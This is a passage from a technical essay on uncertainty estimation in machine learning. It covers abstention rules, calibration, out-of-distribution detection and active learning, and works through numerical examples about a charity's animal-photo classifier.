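Using only part of the uncertainty did more harm. Under zero-one loss, the matched ranking had an average loss of 0.204 with total uncertainty, 0.225 with only the aleatoric part and 0.233 with only the epistemic part. On a second dataset, of poker hands, the losses were 0.156, 0.236 and 0.193 respectively, while all three versions of total uncertainty gave losses between 0.156 and 0.171. Researchers still often use the same abstention curves to evaluate aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Hofman and colleagues call this practice somewhat questionable, because neither estimate alone is the right one for abstaining.

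Total uncertainty depends only on the averaged prediction, so a method can help a program abstain only by improving that average. Consistent with this, Hofman and colleagues found in the recent ImageNet benchmark accompanying the *probly* library that a single ordinary network was highly competitive at selective prediction. The methods that beat it represented uncertainty in quite different ways, and the researchers concluded that the representation mattered less than how the underlying ensemble was built.

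### Passing on only what someone else could do better

Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to abstaining, as if the expert were always right, but the expert would also have to guess on the blurred photograph. Let A be the expected loss of the best possible predictor on a photograph, and E the program's regret. If the expert does exactly as well as the best possible predictor, passing the photograph on has an expected loss of A plus a fixed penalty δ, while answering has an expected loss of A + E. Since A appears in both, the program should abstain only if E is larger than δ.

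Suppose the blurred photograph has A = 0.50 and E = 0.02, the pangolin has A = 0.02 and E = 0.60, and the fee is 0.10. Chow's rule sends both photographs to the expert. The regret-based rule sends only the pangolin, because a second guess at the blurred photograph would gain almost nothing.

Franc and Paplham call this the epistemic reject option. In their loss, the penalty for answering is the answer's loss minus that of the best possible predictor, and the penalty for abstaining is δ. The best possible predictor is unknown, but the program can average this difference over its plausible models. Franc and Paplham prove that the best policy is to abstain when this average, the expected regret, exceeds δ. Under log loss, the expected regret is the mutual information, so the program abstains when the mutual information exceeds δ.

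Their example is a line fitted to ten points. The inputs cluster around zero, and the noise grows as the input increases. At zero the noise variance is 2.66, so a program that abstains when total uncertainty exceeds 2 would abstain in the middle of the data. The noise alone exceeds 2 for all inputs above about −1.1, which is 87% of them. But the ten points determine the line fairly well near zero, where the epistemic variance is roughly 0.3. A program that abstains when epistemic uncertainty exceeds 1 therefore answers there and abstains only far from the data, where a small error in the slope produces a large error in the prediction.

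Whether to disregard unavoidable errors depends on what happens after the program abstains. Disregarding them makes sense if someone else must then answer the same question with the same information, or if the program's owner wants to know where more training data would help. If wrong answers cause harm and abstaining doesn't, Chow's rule is the right one, because an unavoidable error harms people as much as an avoidable one.

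Many users will want some of both, and the weighted-sum theorem of Paplhám and colleagues covers them. For any ceilings on average loss and average regret that some policy can meet, there are a weight λ between 1/2 and 1 and a threshold τ such that the program answers the most inputs by answering exactly when

(1 − λ)A + λE ≤ τ

The proof uses a standard method for optimization under constraints, which assigns a multiplier to each ceiling. If the multiplier is u for loss and v for regret, an answer is worth giving when u(A + E) + vE is below a fixed value. The weight on A is u and the weight on E is u + v. Rescaling them to sum to 1 makes the weight on E λ = (u + v)/(2u + v). When only loss matters, v is zero and λ is 1/2, which is selective prediction by total uncertainty. When only regret matters, u is zero and λ is 1, which is the epistemic reject option. The weight on E is never smaller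 than the weight on A, because regret is part of the loss.

Suppose the program may abstain on only one of two photographs. One is noisy, with A = 0.30 and E = 0.02, and the other is unfamiliar, with A = 0.05 and E = 0.15.

| λ | Score of the noisy photograph | Score of the unfamiliar photograph | The program abstains on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.100 | the noisy one |
| 0.6 | 0.132 | 0.110 | the noisy one |
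| 0.8 | 0.076 | 0.130 | the unfamiliar one |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.150 | the unfamiliar one |

The scores are equal when 0.25(1 − λ) = 0.13λ, or λ ≈ 0.66. Intermediate values of λ can represent experts who can remove some of the noise, perhaps by asking the photographer where the picture was taken. If an expert still incurs a share s of the loss A, the program should abstain when (1 − s)A + E exceeds the fee, which corresponds to λ = 1/(2 − s). At λ ≈ 0.66, the expert can avoid slightly more than half of A.

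The theorem needs the true A and E, which no program has. It also assumes that no scores are tied, which fails under zero-one loss. Regret is then zero on every input where the program picks the class that is really most likely, and these inputs may make up most of a test set. The best policy may have to choose at random among the tied inputs.

The choice of λ matters only where loss and regret rank inputs differently. Paplhám and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional problem in which every quantity is known, and let each rule reject 20% of the inputs. The rule for loss and the rule for regret shared only about two fifths of their rejections. Loss and regret conflicted less on the real photographs of CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of its 10,000 small images. The rank correlation between true loss and true regret there was 0.99, so almost any λ would work.

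That agreement partly reflects how the networks were trained. On five other image datasets, the median correlation was 0.95 for networks trained on one label per image and 0.76 for networks trained on the full spread of annotators' labels. Training on the full spread brings predictions closer to the truth, so noise makes up more of the remaining loss. The two goals may therefore conflict more often as models improve.

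### Finding errors and making fewer of them

Instead of abstaining, the program could give an answer for every photograph and send the most doubtful answers to a reviewer. A natural measure of success is the AUROC for detecting errors, which treats wrong answers as the positive cases. A worse program can have a higher AUROC, so this measure is not equivalent to accuracy on the answered inputs.

Suppose a strong and a weak classifier label the same five photographs, ranked from the most confident prediction to the least. They differ only on the last photograph, which only the strong classifier labels correctly.

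| Classifier | Answers, most confident first | AUROC for errors | Accuracy on the first 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | right, right, right, wrong, right | 0.75 | 100%, 100%, 100%, 75%, 80% | 91% |
| Weak | right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 1 | 100%, 100%, 100%, 75%, 60% | 87% |

The weak classifier has a perfect AUROC because it got one more photograph wrong than the strong classifier did, and its confidence on that photograph happened to be low. It is still never more accurate than the strong classifier, no matter how many photographs the manager has it answer.

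This happened on a large scale in the 2024 ImageNet benchmark of Mucsányi and colleagues. Most methods they compared were within 0.014 of an ordinary network in AUROC for detecting errors. Two evidential methods, which train one network to output a second-order distribution directly, did considerably better. They lost their lead when the benchmark instead averaged accuracy over all levels of abstention, because their classifiers were less accurate. Their advantage in spotting errors also disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required the classifiers to have similar accuracy.

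In the *probly* benchmark of November 2026, Hofman and colleagues report that the same two evidential methods were consistently worse than a single ordinary network at selective prediction on ImageNet. This agrees with the half of the result that was unfavorable to them, though the benchmark did not repeat the comparison by AUROC.

A perfect ranking can't make up for a weak classifier because the number of right answers is limited. If a classifier is right on a share a of all inputs and answers a share c of them, its accuracy on those answers is at most 100% when c is no larger than a, and at most a/c beyond that. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real classifiers fall short of this limit and divide the shortfall among its causes. Poor ranking causes only part of it. Other parts come from noise, since nobody can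 tell in advance which guesses about ambiguous pictures will be right, and from classifiers that are too simple for the problem. The rest comes from chance variation in a finite test set, imperfect training and changes in the data.

By this measure, the weak classifier in the table looks better than the strong one because it reaches its own, lower limit. Its uncertainty score is better, but the system as a whole is worse. Researchers who compare scores therefore often adjust for accuracy. The charity has to choose a whole program, so it should look at the unadjusted accuracy of the answers it will get.

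Two uncertainty scores for the same classifier can have the same AUROC but different average accuracy. Suppose a program labels six photographs and gets two wrong. One score ranks the errors as its most and least confident answers, and another ranks them third and fourth. Both have an AUROC of 0.5, but the accuracy averaged over all levels of abstention is 56% for the first and 74% for the second. AUROC counts every pair in which a wrong answer outranks a right one equally, whereas average accuracy penalizes confident errors more because they remain among the answers at more levels of abstention.

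It is less clear how well a ranking works when the inputs change. Mucsányi and colleagues blurred and distorted the ImageNet test pictures until accuracy fell below 25%, and the AUROC for errors barely moved. On the smaller CIFAR-10, it fell along with accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot also distorted CIFAR-10 pictures and found that accuracy on the answered inputs fell further below its limit as the distortion grew. They saw a similar effect in a cancer detection dataset when the test images came from a different hospital.

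Even the encouraging ImageNet result offers limited protection, because a program with 25% accuracy that answers half of its inputs can be right on at most half of those answers, however well it ranks the inputs. The manager would have to make it abstain far more often, but might not realize this without fresh labels.

### Ranking well and stating the right probability

The reader who wants a percentage cares about the size of the numbers as well as their order. Suppose half of the charity's photographs are clear and half are blurred, and the program correctly labels 90% of the clear ones and 60% of the blurred ones. Three versions of the program give the same labels but state different chances of being right. The calibrated version states 90% for clear photographs and 60% for blurred ones. The squashed version divides these figures by ten and adds 90 points, so it states 99% and 96%. The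 constant version states 75% for every photograph.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is a common measure of miscalibration. To compute it, one groups answers with similar stated probabilities, finds the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The table also shows two ways of using the probabilities to abstain. In one, the program must answer for half of the photographs. In the other, it follows Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.3 for abstaining.

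| Version | Stated chances | ECE | Error rate when answering half | Average cost under Chow's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated | 90%, 60% | 0 | 10% | 0.20 |
| Squashed | 99%, 96% | 0.225 | 10% | 0.25 |
| Constant | 75%, 75% | 0 | 25% | 0.25 |

Squashing doesn't change the order of the photographs, so the squashed version still abstains on exactly the right ones when it must answer half. But its percentages are useless to the reader, and also to a manager who sets a penalty for abstaining. Chow's rule is to abstain when the probability of error exceeds that penalty. A stated 4% chance of error is below a penalty of 0.3, so the program answers every blurred photograph when it should pass them all on. Abstention therefore needs only a good ranking if the manager fixes the share of photographs to answer, but it also needs correct probabilities if the manager fixes a penalty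 and applies it directly.

The squashed version can easily be corrected, since a few hundred labeled photographs are enough to show that labels given 99% are right about 90% of the time and those given 96% about 60% of the time. Correction can't help the constant version, because it doesn't distinguish clear photographs from blurred ones. A proper scoring rule reflects both defects, since its average is the sum of a calibration error, which a perfect correction of the percentages would remove, and a refinement error, which would remain. If the score is the squared difference between the stated chance and the result (1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong), the squashed version has a calibration error of 0.069 and a refinement error of 0.165, for a total of 0.234. The constant version has a calibration error of 0 and a refinement error of 0.188, so its total is lower, though the squashed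 version's would be lower after correction.

*CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of dozens of methods for correcting probabilities after training, therefore measures the two parts separately. Only reductions in the first part count as improvements in calibration, and the benchmark also records any damage to the second.

Temperature scaling, the most widely used correction, divides the inputs to the network's softmax by a constant T chosen to fit a set of labeled examples. This is the same as raising each class probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A T above 1 makes every prediction less confident. The Laplace method, another way to soften overconfident predictions, puts a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights and averages the network's predictions over it.

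In the 2024 ImageNet benchmark, Mucsányi and colleagues found that these two methods ranked errors no better than an ordinary network but had a far lower ECE. Both methods had used extra labeled data to adjust their probabilities, which in effect specialized them for calibration.

Rabanser and Papernot found the same pattern in 2025 on CIFAR-100, with three networks of different sizes. Temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE but hardly changed how well the networks abstained. Deep ensembles of five networks improved abstention the most, because averaging several predictions changes how the inputs rank by confidence.

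Temperature scaling can change how predictions rank by confidence, but only when there are three or more classes. With two, the less confident of two predictions stays less confident at any temperature. For example, one photograph might have probabilities p = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and another q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). At T = 2, p is unchanged but q becomes about (0.46, 0.27, 0.27), so the program goes from being more confident about q to being more confident about p. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge such reversals and cite earlier experiments in which the reversals slightly improved error detection, but they argue that the effect is inherently small.

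Some corrections make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in an interval with a single value, so the program has to choose at random among the photographs in that interval. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using it for abstention. They also advise against methods that adjust each class separately, which lowered the AUROC for spotting errors in a study they cite.

Comparing the calibration of uncorrected models can also be misleading, because temperature scaling is so easy to apply. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) tested several models on two sets of medical images. On one set, an evidential model had the lowest ECE at first, but the order reversed on average once each model had its own fitted temperature. On the other, the evidential model had no such lead to begin with. A hospital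 that chose the evidential model for its original ECE would have chosen it for an advantage that other models could gain by fitting one number.

A strict enough calibration requirement also ensures correct ranking. The constant version is calibrated over all photographs, but not over the blurred ones, where it states 75% and is right 60% of the time. A program calibrated within every recognizable group of photographs would have to distinguish clear from blurred, and would then rank them correctly too. Rabanser and Papernot describe a test for this, based on work by Gollakota and colleagues, in which a second model is trained to predict, from everything the program computes about an input, whether its answer is wrong. If the second model does no better than the program's own stated confidence, little ranking error remains. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, temperature scaling did not achieve this,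 whereas deep ensembles predicted their own losses reliably.

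## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Suppose the program was trained on the charity's own archive of photographs, and a volunteer accidentally uploads a batch from somewhere else. To find the stray photographs, the engineer only has to tell the two sources apart. It doesn't matter which animals the photographs show or whether the program labels them correctly.

### The best score is a density ratio

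Let p_in(x) be how common a photograph like x is in the archive, and p_out(x) how common it is in the other source. A detector can make two kinds of mistake, flagging a familiar photograph or missing an unfamiliar one. If the two kinds have costs a and b, the engineer wants to minimize

a × (share of the archive flagged) + b × (share of the other source missed)

Flagging x adds a·p_in(x) to the first term and removes b·p_out(x) from the second. The detector should therefore flag x exactly when

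p_out(x) / p_in(x) > a/b

No other detector with the same false-alarm rate can miss fewer unfamiliar photographs, because its total penalty would then be below the minimum. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. Changing the penalties moves the threshold but does not change how the photographs are ranked. As Paplhám and colleagues point out, a score that catches the most unfamiliar inputs at every false-alarm rate also has the highest possible AUROC, the usual benchmark measure, so the density ratio is the best score by that measure too.

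Suppose the photographs fall into four kinds:

| Kind of photograph | Share of the archive | Share of the other source | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp, by day | 70% | 20% | 0.29 |
| Blurred | 20% | 10% | 0.50 |
| In snow | 2% | 1% | 0.50 |
| At night | 8% | 69% | 8.6 |

An engineer who can tolerate false alarms on 8% of the archive should flag all the night photographs, which would catch 69% of the strays. Flagging the rarest kinds first would use a quarter of the allowed false alarms on snow photographs and catch only 53% of the strays. Flagging blurred photographs because they are the hardest to label would catch 4%.

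Even with the best ranking, most flags can be false alarms. If one incoming photograph in 100 comes from the other source, only 8% of the flagged night photographs come from that source. The AUROC does not depend on how common these photographs are, so it cannot be used to detect this problem.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio contains no labels or prediction loss, so the volunteer who names one species and the colleague who asks yes-or-no questions could share a detector, even though they need different measures of uncertainty. In the one-dimensional problem that Paplhám and colleagues constructed, the best rule for abstaining selects inputs in the noisy region, while the best detector selects inputs where training data are sparse. At most 1% of the inputs that either one selects are selected by both.

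The ratio also stays the same as the training set grows, because it depends only on the two sources, while epistemic uncertainty generally shrinks. Suppose a model fits a line through the origin to n noisy points at x = 1, with a noise variance of 1 and no prior information about the slope. The variance of the slope is 1/n, so the variance of the line's height at x = 10 is 100/n. That is 1 after 100 points and 0.01 after 10,000, although every training input was at x = 1. A detector with a fixed threshold on this variance will eventually stop flagging x = 10.

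In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a general argument against using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited familiar data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty vanishes. If epistemic uncertainty were the right score, they reason, no input could then count as unfamiliar. They also trained a Bayesian last layer to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart, and found that detection got worse as the training set grew, until it was close to that of an ordinary network.

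A drop in epistemic uncertainty doesn't by itself worsen a ranking, however. In the line example, the variance at x = 10 is always 100 times the variance at x = 1, so the AUROC would stay the same. But Li and colleagues plotted the highest class probability of the averaged prediction, which also reflects ambiguity about the label, and increasingly reflects only that ambiguity as the epistemic part shrinks. Nor does every model become certain everywhere. A model in which only nearby inputs are related can stay uncertain far from its data, no matter how many familiar examples it is trained on.

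### Why rarity is not enough

The engineer can estimate p_in from the archive but usually has no sample from the other source. Without one, the engineer can simply flag inputs that are rare in the archive. This is optimal if the other source is spread evenly over all possible inputs, since p_out is then constant, but it can perform poorly otherwise.

Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a variance of 1. The logarithm of the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density is 2x − 2, so the best detector flags large values of x. A detector based on rarity among familiar inputs gives −3 and 3 the same score, although the ratio is about 55 at 3 and 0.0003 at −3. Its AUROC is 0.855, compared with 0.921 for the best detector.

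A worse model of the familiar data would detect unfamiliar inputs better here. If someone wrongly centers the familiar bell curve far to the left of 0, the estimated density falls steadily as x increases, which gives the right ranking. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with real images. They fitted bell curves to the features a network computes from ImageNet pictures. As they deliberately made the fit worse, detection of unfamiliar pictures steadily improved.

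Rarity also depends on the scale of measurement. Measuring brightness on a logarithmic scale changes which values have a low density, but it doesn't change the ratio of two densities at the same value, because the change of scale cancels out.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that works with any trained classifier. It measures how far an image is from the training data, using the features that the network computes at its internal layers:

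1. Run the training images through the network and record their features at one layer. Compute the average feature vector μ_c for each class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how features spread around their class averages.
2. For a new image with features f, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c) to each class, and keep the smallest.
3. Change every pixel very slightly in the direction that reduces this distance, then measure again. Lee and colleagues found that this separates familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly.
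4. Do the same at the other layers, and add up the distances with a weight for each layer. A logistic regression learns the weights from validation examples.

The Mahalanobis distance takes the usual spread into account. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 gives a squared distance of 1 in the first feature and 16 in the second.

Lee and colleagues tested each step on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as the unfamiliar images. The middle column shows the share of house numbers that each version flagged as unfamiliar while accepting 95% of the CIFAR-10 images.

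| Score | House numbers caught | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest class probability | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| Distance at the last hidden layer | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| The same, with changed pixels | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| Distances at all layers | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| All layers, with changed pixels | 96.4% | 0.991 |

The weighting in step 4 brings the detector closest to the ideal score. A logistic regression trained on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images estimates the logarithm of the density ratio, to the extent that it can be inferred from the distances. But the ratio it estimates depends on which unfamiliar images are in the validation set. Lee and colleagues report that they could also tune the method on familiar images alone without losing performance.

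### Tuned for one severity

Mucsányi and colleagues used a validation set of familiar and unfamiliar images in their 2024 benchmark. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. The main test used severity two, which lowers classification accuracy by 27%. The Mahalanobis detector came first, and it was the only method trained on unfamiliar images, which were corrupted at the same severity.

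The Mahalanobis detector lost its advantage when the task changed slightly. Every method improved as the corruptions grew more severe and so easier to detect, but it improved less than the others. At severity three, deep ensembles and a variant with shared layers that needs less compute overtook it. At severities four and five, it did worse than an ordinary network.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) ranked last at severity two, with an AUROC of 0.675. It uses much the same idea, but it estimates density only from familiar images. It fits a bell curve to each class's features and flags images in regions of low density. It also constrains the network during training so that distances between features better reflect distances between inputs.

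Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that tailoring a method to the task matters more than the intuition behind it. The reversal at severity three supports this, but the gap between the two detectors is weaker evidence. Unlike DDU, the Mahalanobis detector also combines several layers and alters the pixels, and these two steps accounted for most of the gain in Lee and colleagues' own test. The benchmark therefore can't show how much of the Mahalanobis detector's lead came from seeing the right corruptions in advance.

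### Which measure of disagreement works best

An engineer who has an ensemble but no examples of unfamiliar inputs still has to choose an uncertainty score. Hofman and colleagues compared mutual information with the Brier and zero-one versions of epistemic uncertainty on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, the scenes dataset Places365 and the house numbers. The AUROCs with ensembles were as follows.

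| Unfamiliar images | Mutual information | Brier | Zero-one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| House numbers | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

Mutual information also came first on all three datasets when the researchers used dropout or a Laplace approximation instead of an ensemble. Its lead over the Brier version was at most 0.013, and for ensembles on house numbers it was smaller than the variation between runs. The zero-one version was worse in every case, by 0.037 to 0.134.

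The zero-one version does badly because it scores every input zero when the models agree on the top class, which leaves many inputs tied. Suppose the models agree on the top class for 90% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones. Even if the score ranked all the other images perfectly, its AUROC could not exceed 0.725. Hofman and colleagues suggest that mutual information does well because log loss penalizes overconfident predictions.

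These results don't contradict the density-ratio result, because Hofman and colleagues compared three epistemic measures only with one another, not with the ideal score. No theorem shows that log loss is the right choice for this task, as one does for matching the loss in selective prediction. There is also room for improvement, since Lee and colleagues' full detector reached 0.991 on the same pair of datasets, CIFAR-10 and house numbers, though with a larger network.

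Mutual information may not be the best score for a given set of predictions. On the ImageNet-C benchmark, Mucsányi and colleagues found that measures of disagreement were often not the best for detection. For a network with a Gaussian process as its last layer, expected entropy, an aleatoric measure, did notably better than mutual information. With dropout, the two did about equally well at low severities, but mutual information fell behind as the corruptions grew worse. Hofman and colleagues warn that the task depends on the kind of unfamiliar input, so the success of mutual information in their tests may not carry over to others.

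### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues think that choosing a different score would not fix the problem. An uncertainty score measures how unsure the classifier is about which of its known labels to assign, and a feature distance measures how unusual an input's features are. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source than the training data. They show that inputs from another source can score low on these measures and that inputs from the training source can score high.

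A model can be uncertain about an input that resembles its training data. Many ImageNet pictures, for example, contain several objects and so have several correct labels. Uncertainty scores barely separated these pictures from pictures of new classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

A model can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs. After training on cars and trucks, a small network labeled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labeled real trucks. Another network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, but that task didn't require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

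These are small networks, but larger ones have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet against three unfamiliar datasets. When they set a threshold on the highest class probability that accepted 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average. On the hardest dataset, which has new classes similar to ImageNet's, the share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 83% for a small network to 56% for a very large one pretrained on internet-scale data.

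They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to see how much of the error was unavoidable. Even for the largest model, its AUROC was below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That claim is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate some of the images that the linear one could not. They also found that the features that worked best for detecting one unfamiliar dataset made the others harder to detect. The density ratio would lead us to expect this, because a different p_out requires a different score.

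Training a network on unfamiliar examples helps only if they resemble the unfamiliar inputs it later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then recognized bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

The objection shows that an uncertainty score is a proxy for how unfamiliar an input is. The score can still be useful, since its AUROC of 0.86 is far better than chance and it requires no unfamiliar examples. But the engineer can't assume that a better estimate of uncertainty will be a better detector.

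### Tying detection to the program's errors

One reply is that most people who want to detect inputs from a different source want to do so to avoid acting on wrong answers. Paplhám and colleagues note that the best score changes when detection is tied to the classifier's task, as in selective prediction with unfamiliar inputs mixed in.

A simple version shows how. Suppose a share π of incoming photographs comes from the other source and shows only species that the program can't name, so every answer there is wrong and costs 1. On familiar photographs, the costs are those of Chow's rule, r(x) for answering and ε for abstaining. Abstaining on an unfamiliar photograph is free. Comparing the expected cost of answering with that of abstaining gives the rule

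abstain if r(x) + w · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > ε, where w = π/(1 − π)

The best score is now a sum of the expected loss and the density ratio, so it depends on the labels again. Suppose the program mislabels half of the archive's blurred photographs and a tenth of its night photographs, and the density ratios are those in the first table. If 1% of incoming photographs are strays, the blurred ones score 0.51 and the night ones 0.19, so the program should abstain on blurred photographs first. If 10% are strays, the scores are 0.56 and 1.06, so it should abstain on night photographs first.

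This resolves half of the objection. Flagging a familiar picture with an uncertain label is a false alarm if the goal is only to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it may be right if the goal is to decide when to abstain. A network that confidently calls a dog a truck fails under either goal.

### Unfamiliar in what way

Researchers use the term out-of-distribution for several kinds of change, and users usually want a different response to each.

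| Change | Example | Can the program still be right? | Sensible response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New class | A giraffe shown to a program that knows only seals and penguins | No | Flag it |
| Corruption | A seal photographed through fog | Usually | Answer, unless the error risk is too high |
| New domain | Scans from a different hospital | Often | Answer, and check accuracy on new labels |

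Good detection can conflict with good performance in the last two rows. Designers try to keep a classifier's predictions the same when an image is shifted, noisy or from a different camera. The more they succeed, the harder it is to detect the change from the predictions. Li and colleagues demonstrated the conflict with outlier exposure, a method that trains a network to be uncertain on a set of outside images. It improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered or differently sourced images of familiar classes.

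The word "unfamiliar" also doesn't specify which differences from the training data count. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, each dog breed is on average a hundredth as common as each cat breed, so a detector based on breed frequency would rate almost any dog as far more unusual than a cat. That makes no sense if the goal is to detect pictures of other animals.

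A photograph of a pangolin raises the same difficulty. It is rare, but it belongs in the archive. If the stray photographs come from a forest reserve full of pangolins, its density ratio is high and the engineer should flag it. If the strays are pictures of people's pets, the ratio is close to zero, and a pangolin is one of the surest signs that a photograph belongs to the charity.

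## Choosing which examples to label

The charity has thousands of unlabeled photographs, and its expert has time to label only a few hundred. Decisions to abstain or raise a flag concern the program as it is now, but a label helps only after the program is retrained, and mostly on photographs not yet taken. Whoever chooses the photographs to label therefore has to predict how the labels will change the program.

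### The value of one label

Let D be the labeled photographs, and let R(D) be the average loss on future photographs of a program trained on D. The goal of active learning is to choose the photographs whose labels make R(D) as low as possible after retraining. Nobody can search for the best set directly, because there are more than 10²³ ways to choose 10 photographs out of 1,000, and even with two classes each set could have any of 1,024 combinations of labels. Labelers therefore choose greedily, picking the best single photograph, retraining and repeating, although this doesn't generally produce the best set.

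For a single label, the best score is the expected error reduction, which Roy and McCallum proposed in 2001:

expected error reduction of x = R(D) − E[R(D with x and its label added)]

The expectation is over the labels that x might receive. The loss that even the best possible predictor would incur is the same before and after labeling x, so it cancels. As Paplhám and colleagues point out, this leaves the expected fall in regret, averaged over all future inputs. The program's current regret on x does not appear as a separate term.

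Suppose the charity's cameras photograph only penguins and seals. Dusk photographs will make up 40% of future pictures, and pictures from a thermal camera that someone tried once will make up 0.1%. The program has two equally plausible models for each kind of picture. For thermal pictures, one model gives a 90% chance of a seal and the other gives 10%. For dusk pictures, one gives 70% and the other 30%. Labels for one kind of picture provide no information about the other.

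The program's averaged prediction is 50% for both thermal and dusk pictures, so its expected error rate is also 50%. If the expert labels one thermal picture as a seal, the first model's probability rises to 0.9. The chance of a seal in the next thermal picture becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the expected error rate on thermal pictures falls to 18%. The same calculation for dusk pictures gives an expected error rate of 42%.

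| Kind | Share of future pictures | Mutual information | Fall in error on that kind | Fall in error overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermal | 0.1% | 0.368 | 32 points | 0.032 points |
| Dusk | 40% | 0.082 | 8 points | 3.2 points |

Total entropy is the same for both kinds of picture, and mutual information is higher for the thermal one. But a label for the dusk picture is 100 times as useful, because almost no future picture will resemble the thermal one. Likewise, a third pangolin example is worth labeling only if the program will be given more pictures of pangolins, or of animals similar enough for the label to help.

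Bayes' rule made these updates easy. A neural network has to train again for every possible label of every candidate, because one new example can change its predictions on any input. With a pool of 50,000 pictures in ten classes, choosing one picture to label means training 500,000 networks. The formula also requires the true label probabilities and the true loss on future inputs. Roy and McCallum used the model's own predictions in place of the true probabilities, and the pool in place of future inputs.

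The exact calculation is feasible in a few simple cases. In ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, the retrained prediction is a linear function of the new label, so it can be calculated without retraining. *Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction* (Mussmann, Reisler and colleagues, 2022) notes that the computation needed for retraining has kept the method from wide use with deep networks. The paper derives a version that needs less computation and works with sampled models, such as those from dropout.

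### Learning about the model

A labeler can avoid retraining by aiming instead to learn as much as possible about the model's parameters. The best score for one label is then the mutual information, which the labeler can compute from the models' existing predictions. Used this way, the score is called BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement).

Some information about the parameters has no bearing on the predictions anyone needs. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. A Gaussian process models a curve, and the user cares only about its height at inputs between 0 and 1. The labeler measures the curve at the M points M, 2M and so on up to M². As M increases, the measurements' information about the whole curve grows without limit, while their information about the part between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

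With their settings and M = 10, each measurement yields about ½ ln 2 = 0.35 nats of information, because the noise has the same variance as the curve and distant points are almost unrelated. The ten measurements together yield about 3.5 nats. But the nearest measurement is at 10, and its correlation with the curve's height at 1 is e⁻⁸¹, which is effectively zero.

A larger pool can make this worse. In one of their experiments, accuracy under BALD fell as the pool grew, even though every pool came from the same source as the test data. A larger pool contains more unusual examples, and choosing the examples with the highest scores picks them out. They also cite work on answering questions about images, where BALD did no better than random choice until researchers heavily curated the pool.

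Removing rare inputs beforehand does not always work, because a rare input can share features with common ones, which makes its label useful. For example, discarding every pangolin for being rare might remove the best available examples of scales.

Choosing many pictures to label at once causes a separate problem, because the highest-scoring pictures in a pool may all be near-copies of one another. Two thermal pictures from the same burst each have a mutual information of 0.368 nats, but their labels together provide only 0.514 nats about the model, not 0.736, because the second label partly repeats the information in the first.

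### Learning about future predictions

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues propose scoring an input x by its expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which is the mutual information between the label of x and the label of a future input, averaged over future inputs. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to David MacKay's work in 1992.

With several models, the calculation compares the models' average probability that two thermal pictures both show seals, (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1)/2 = 0.41, with the probability if the labels were unrelated, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Because these differ, a label for one picture gives information about the other, in this case 0.222 nats. For two dusk pictures, it gives only 0.013 nats. Weighting each amount by that type's share of future pictures gives an EPIG of 0.0002 for the thermal picture and 0.005 for the dusk picture, so the labeler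 now picks the dusk picture.

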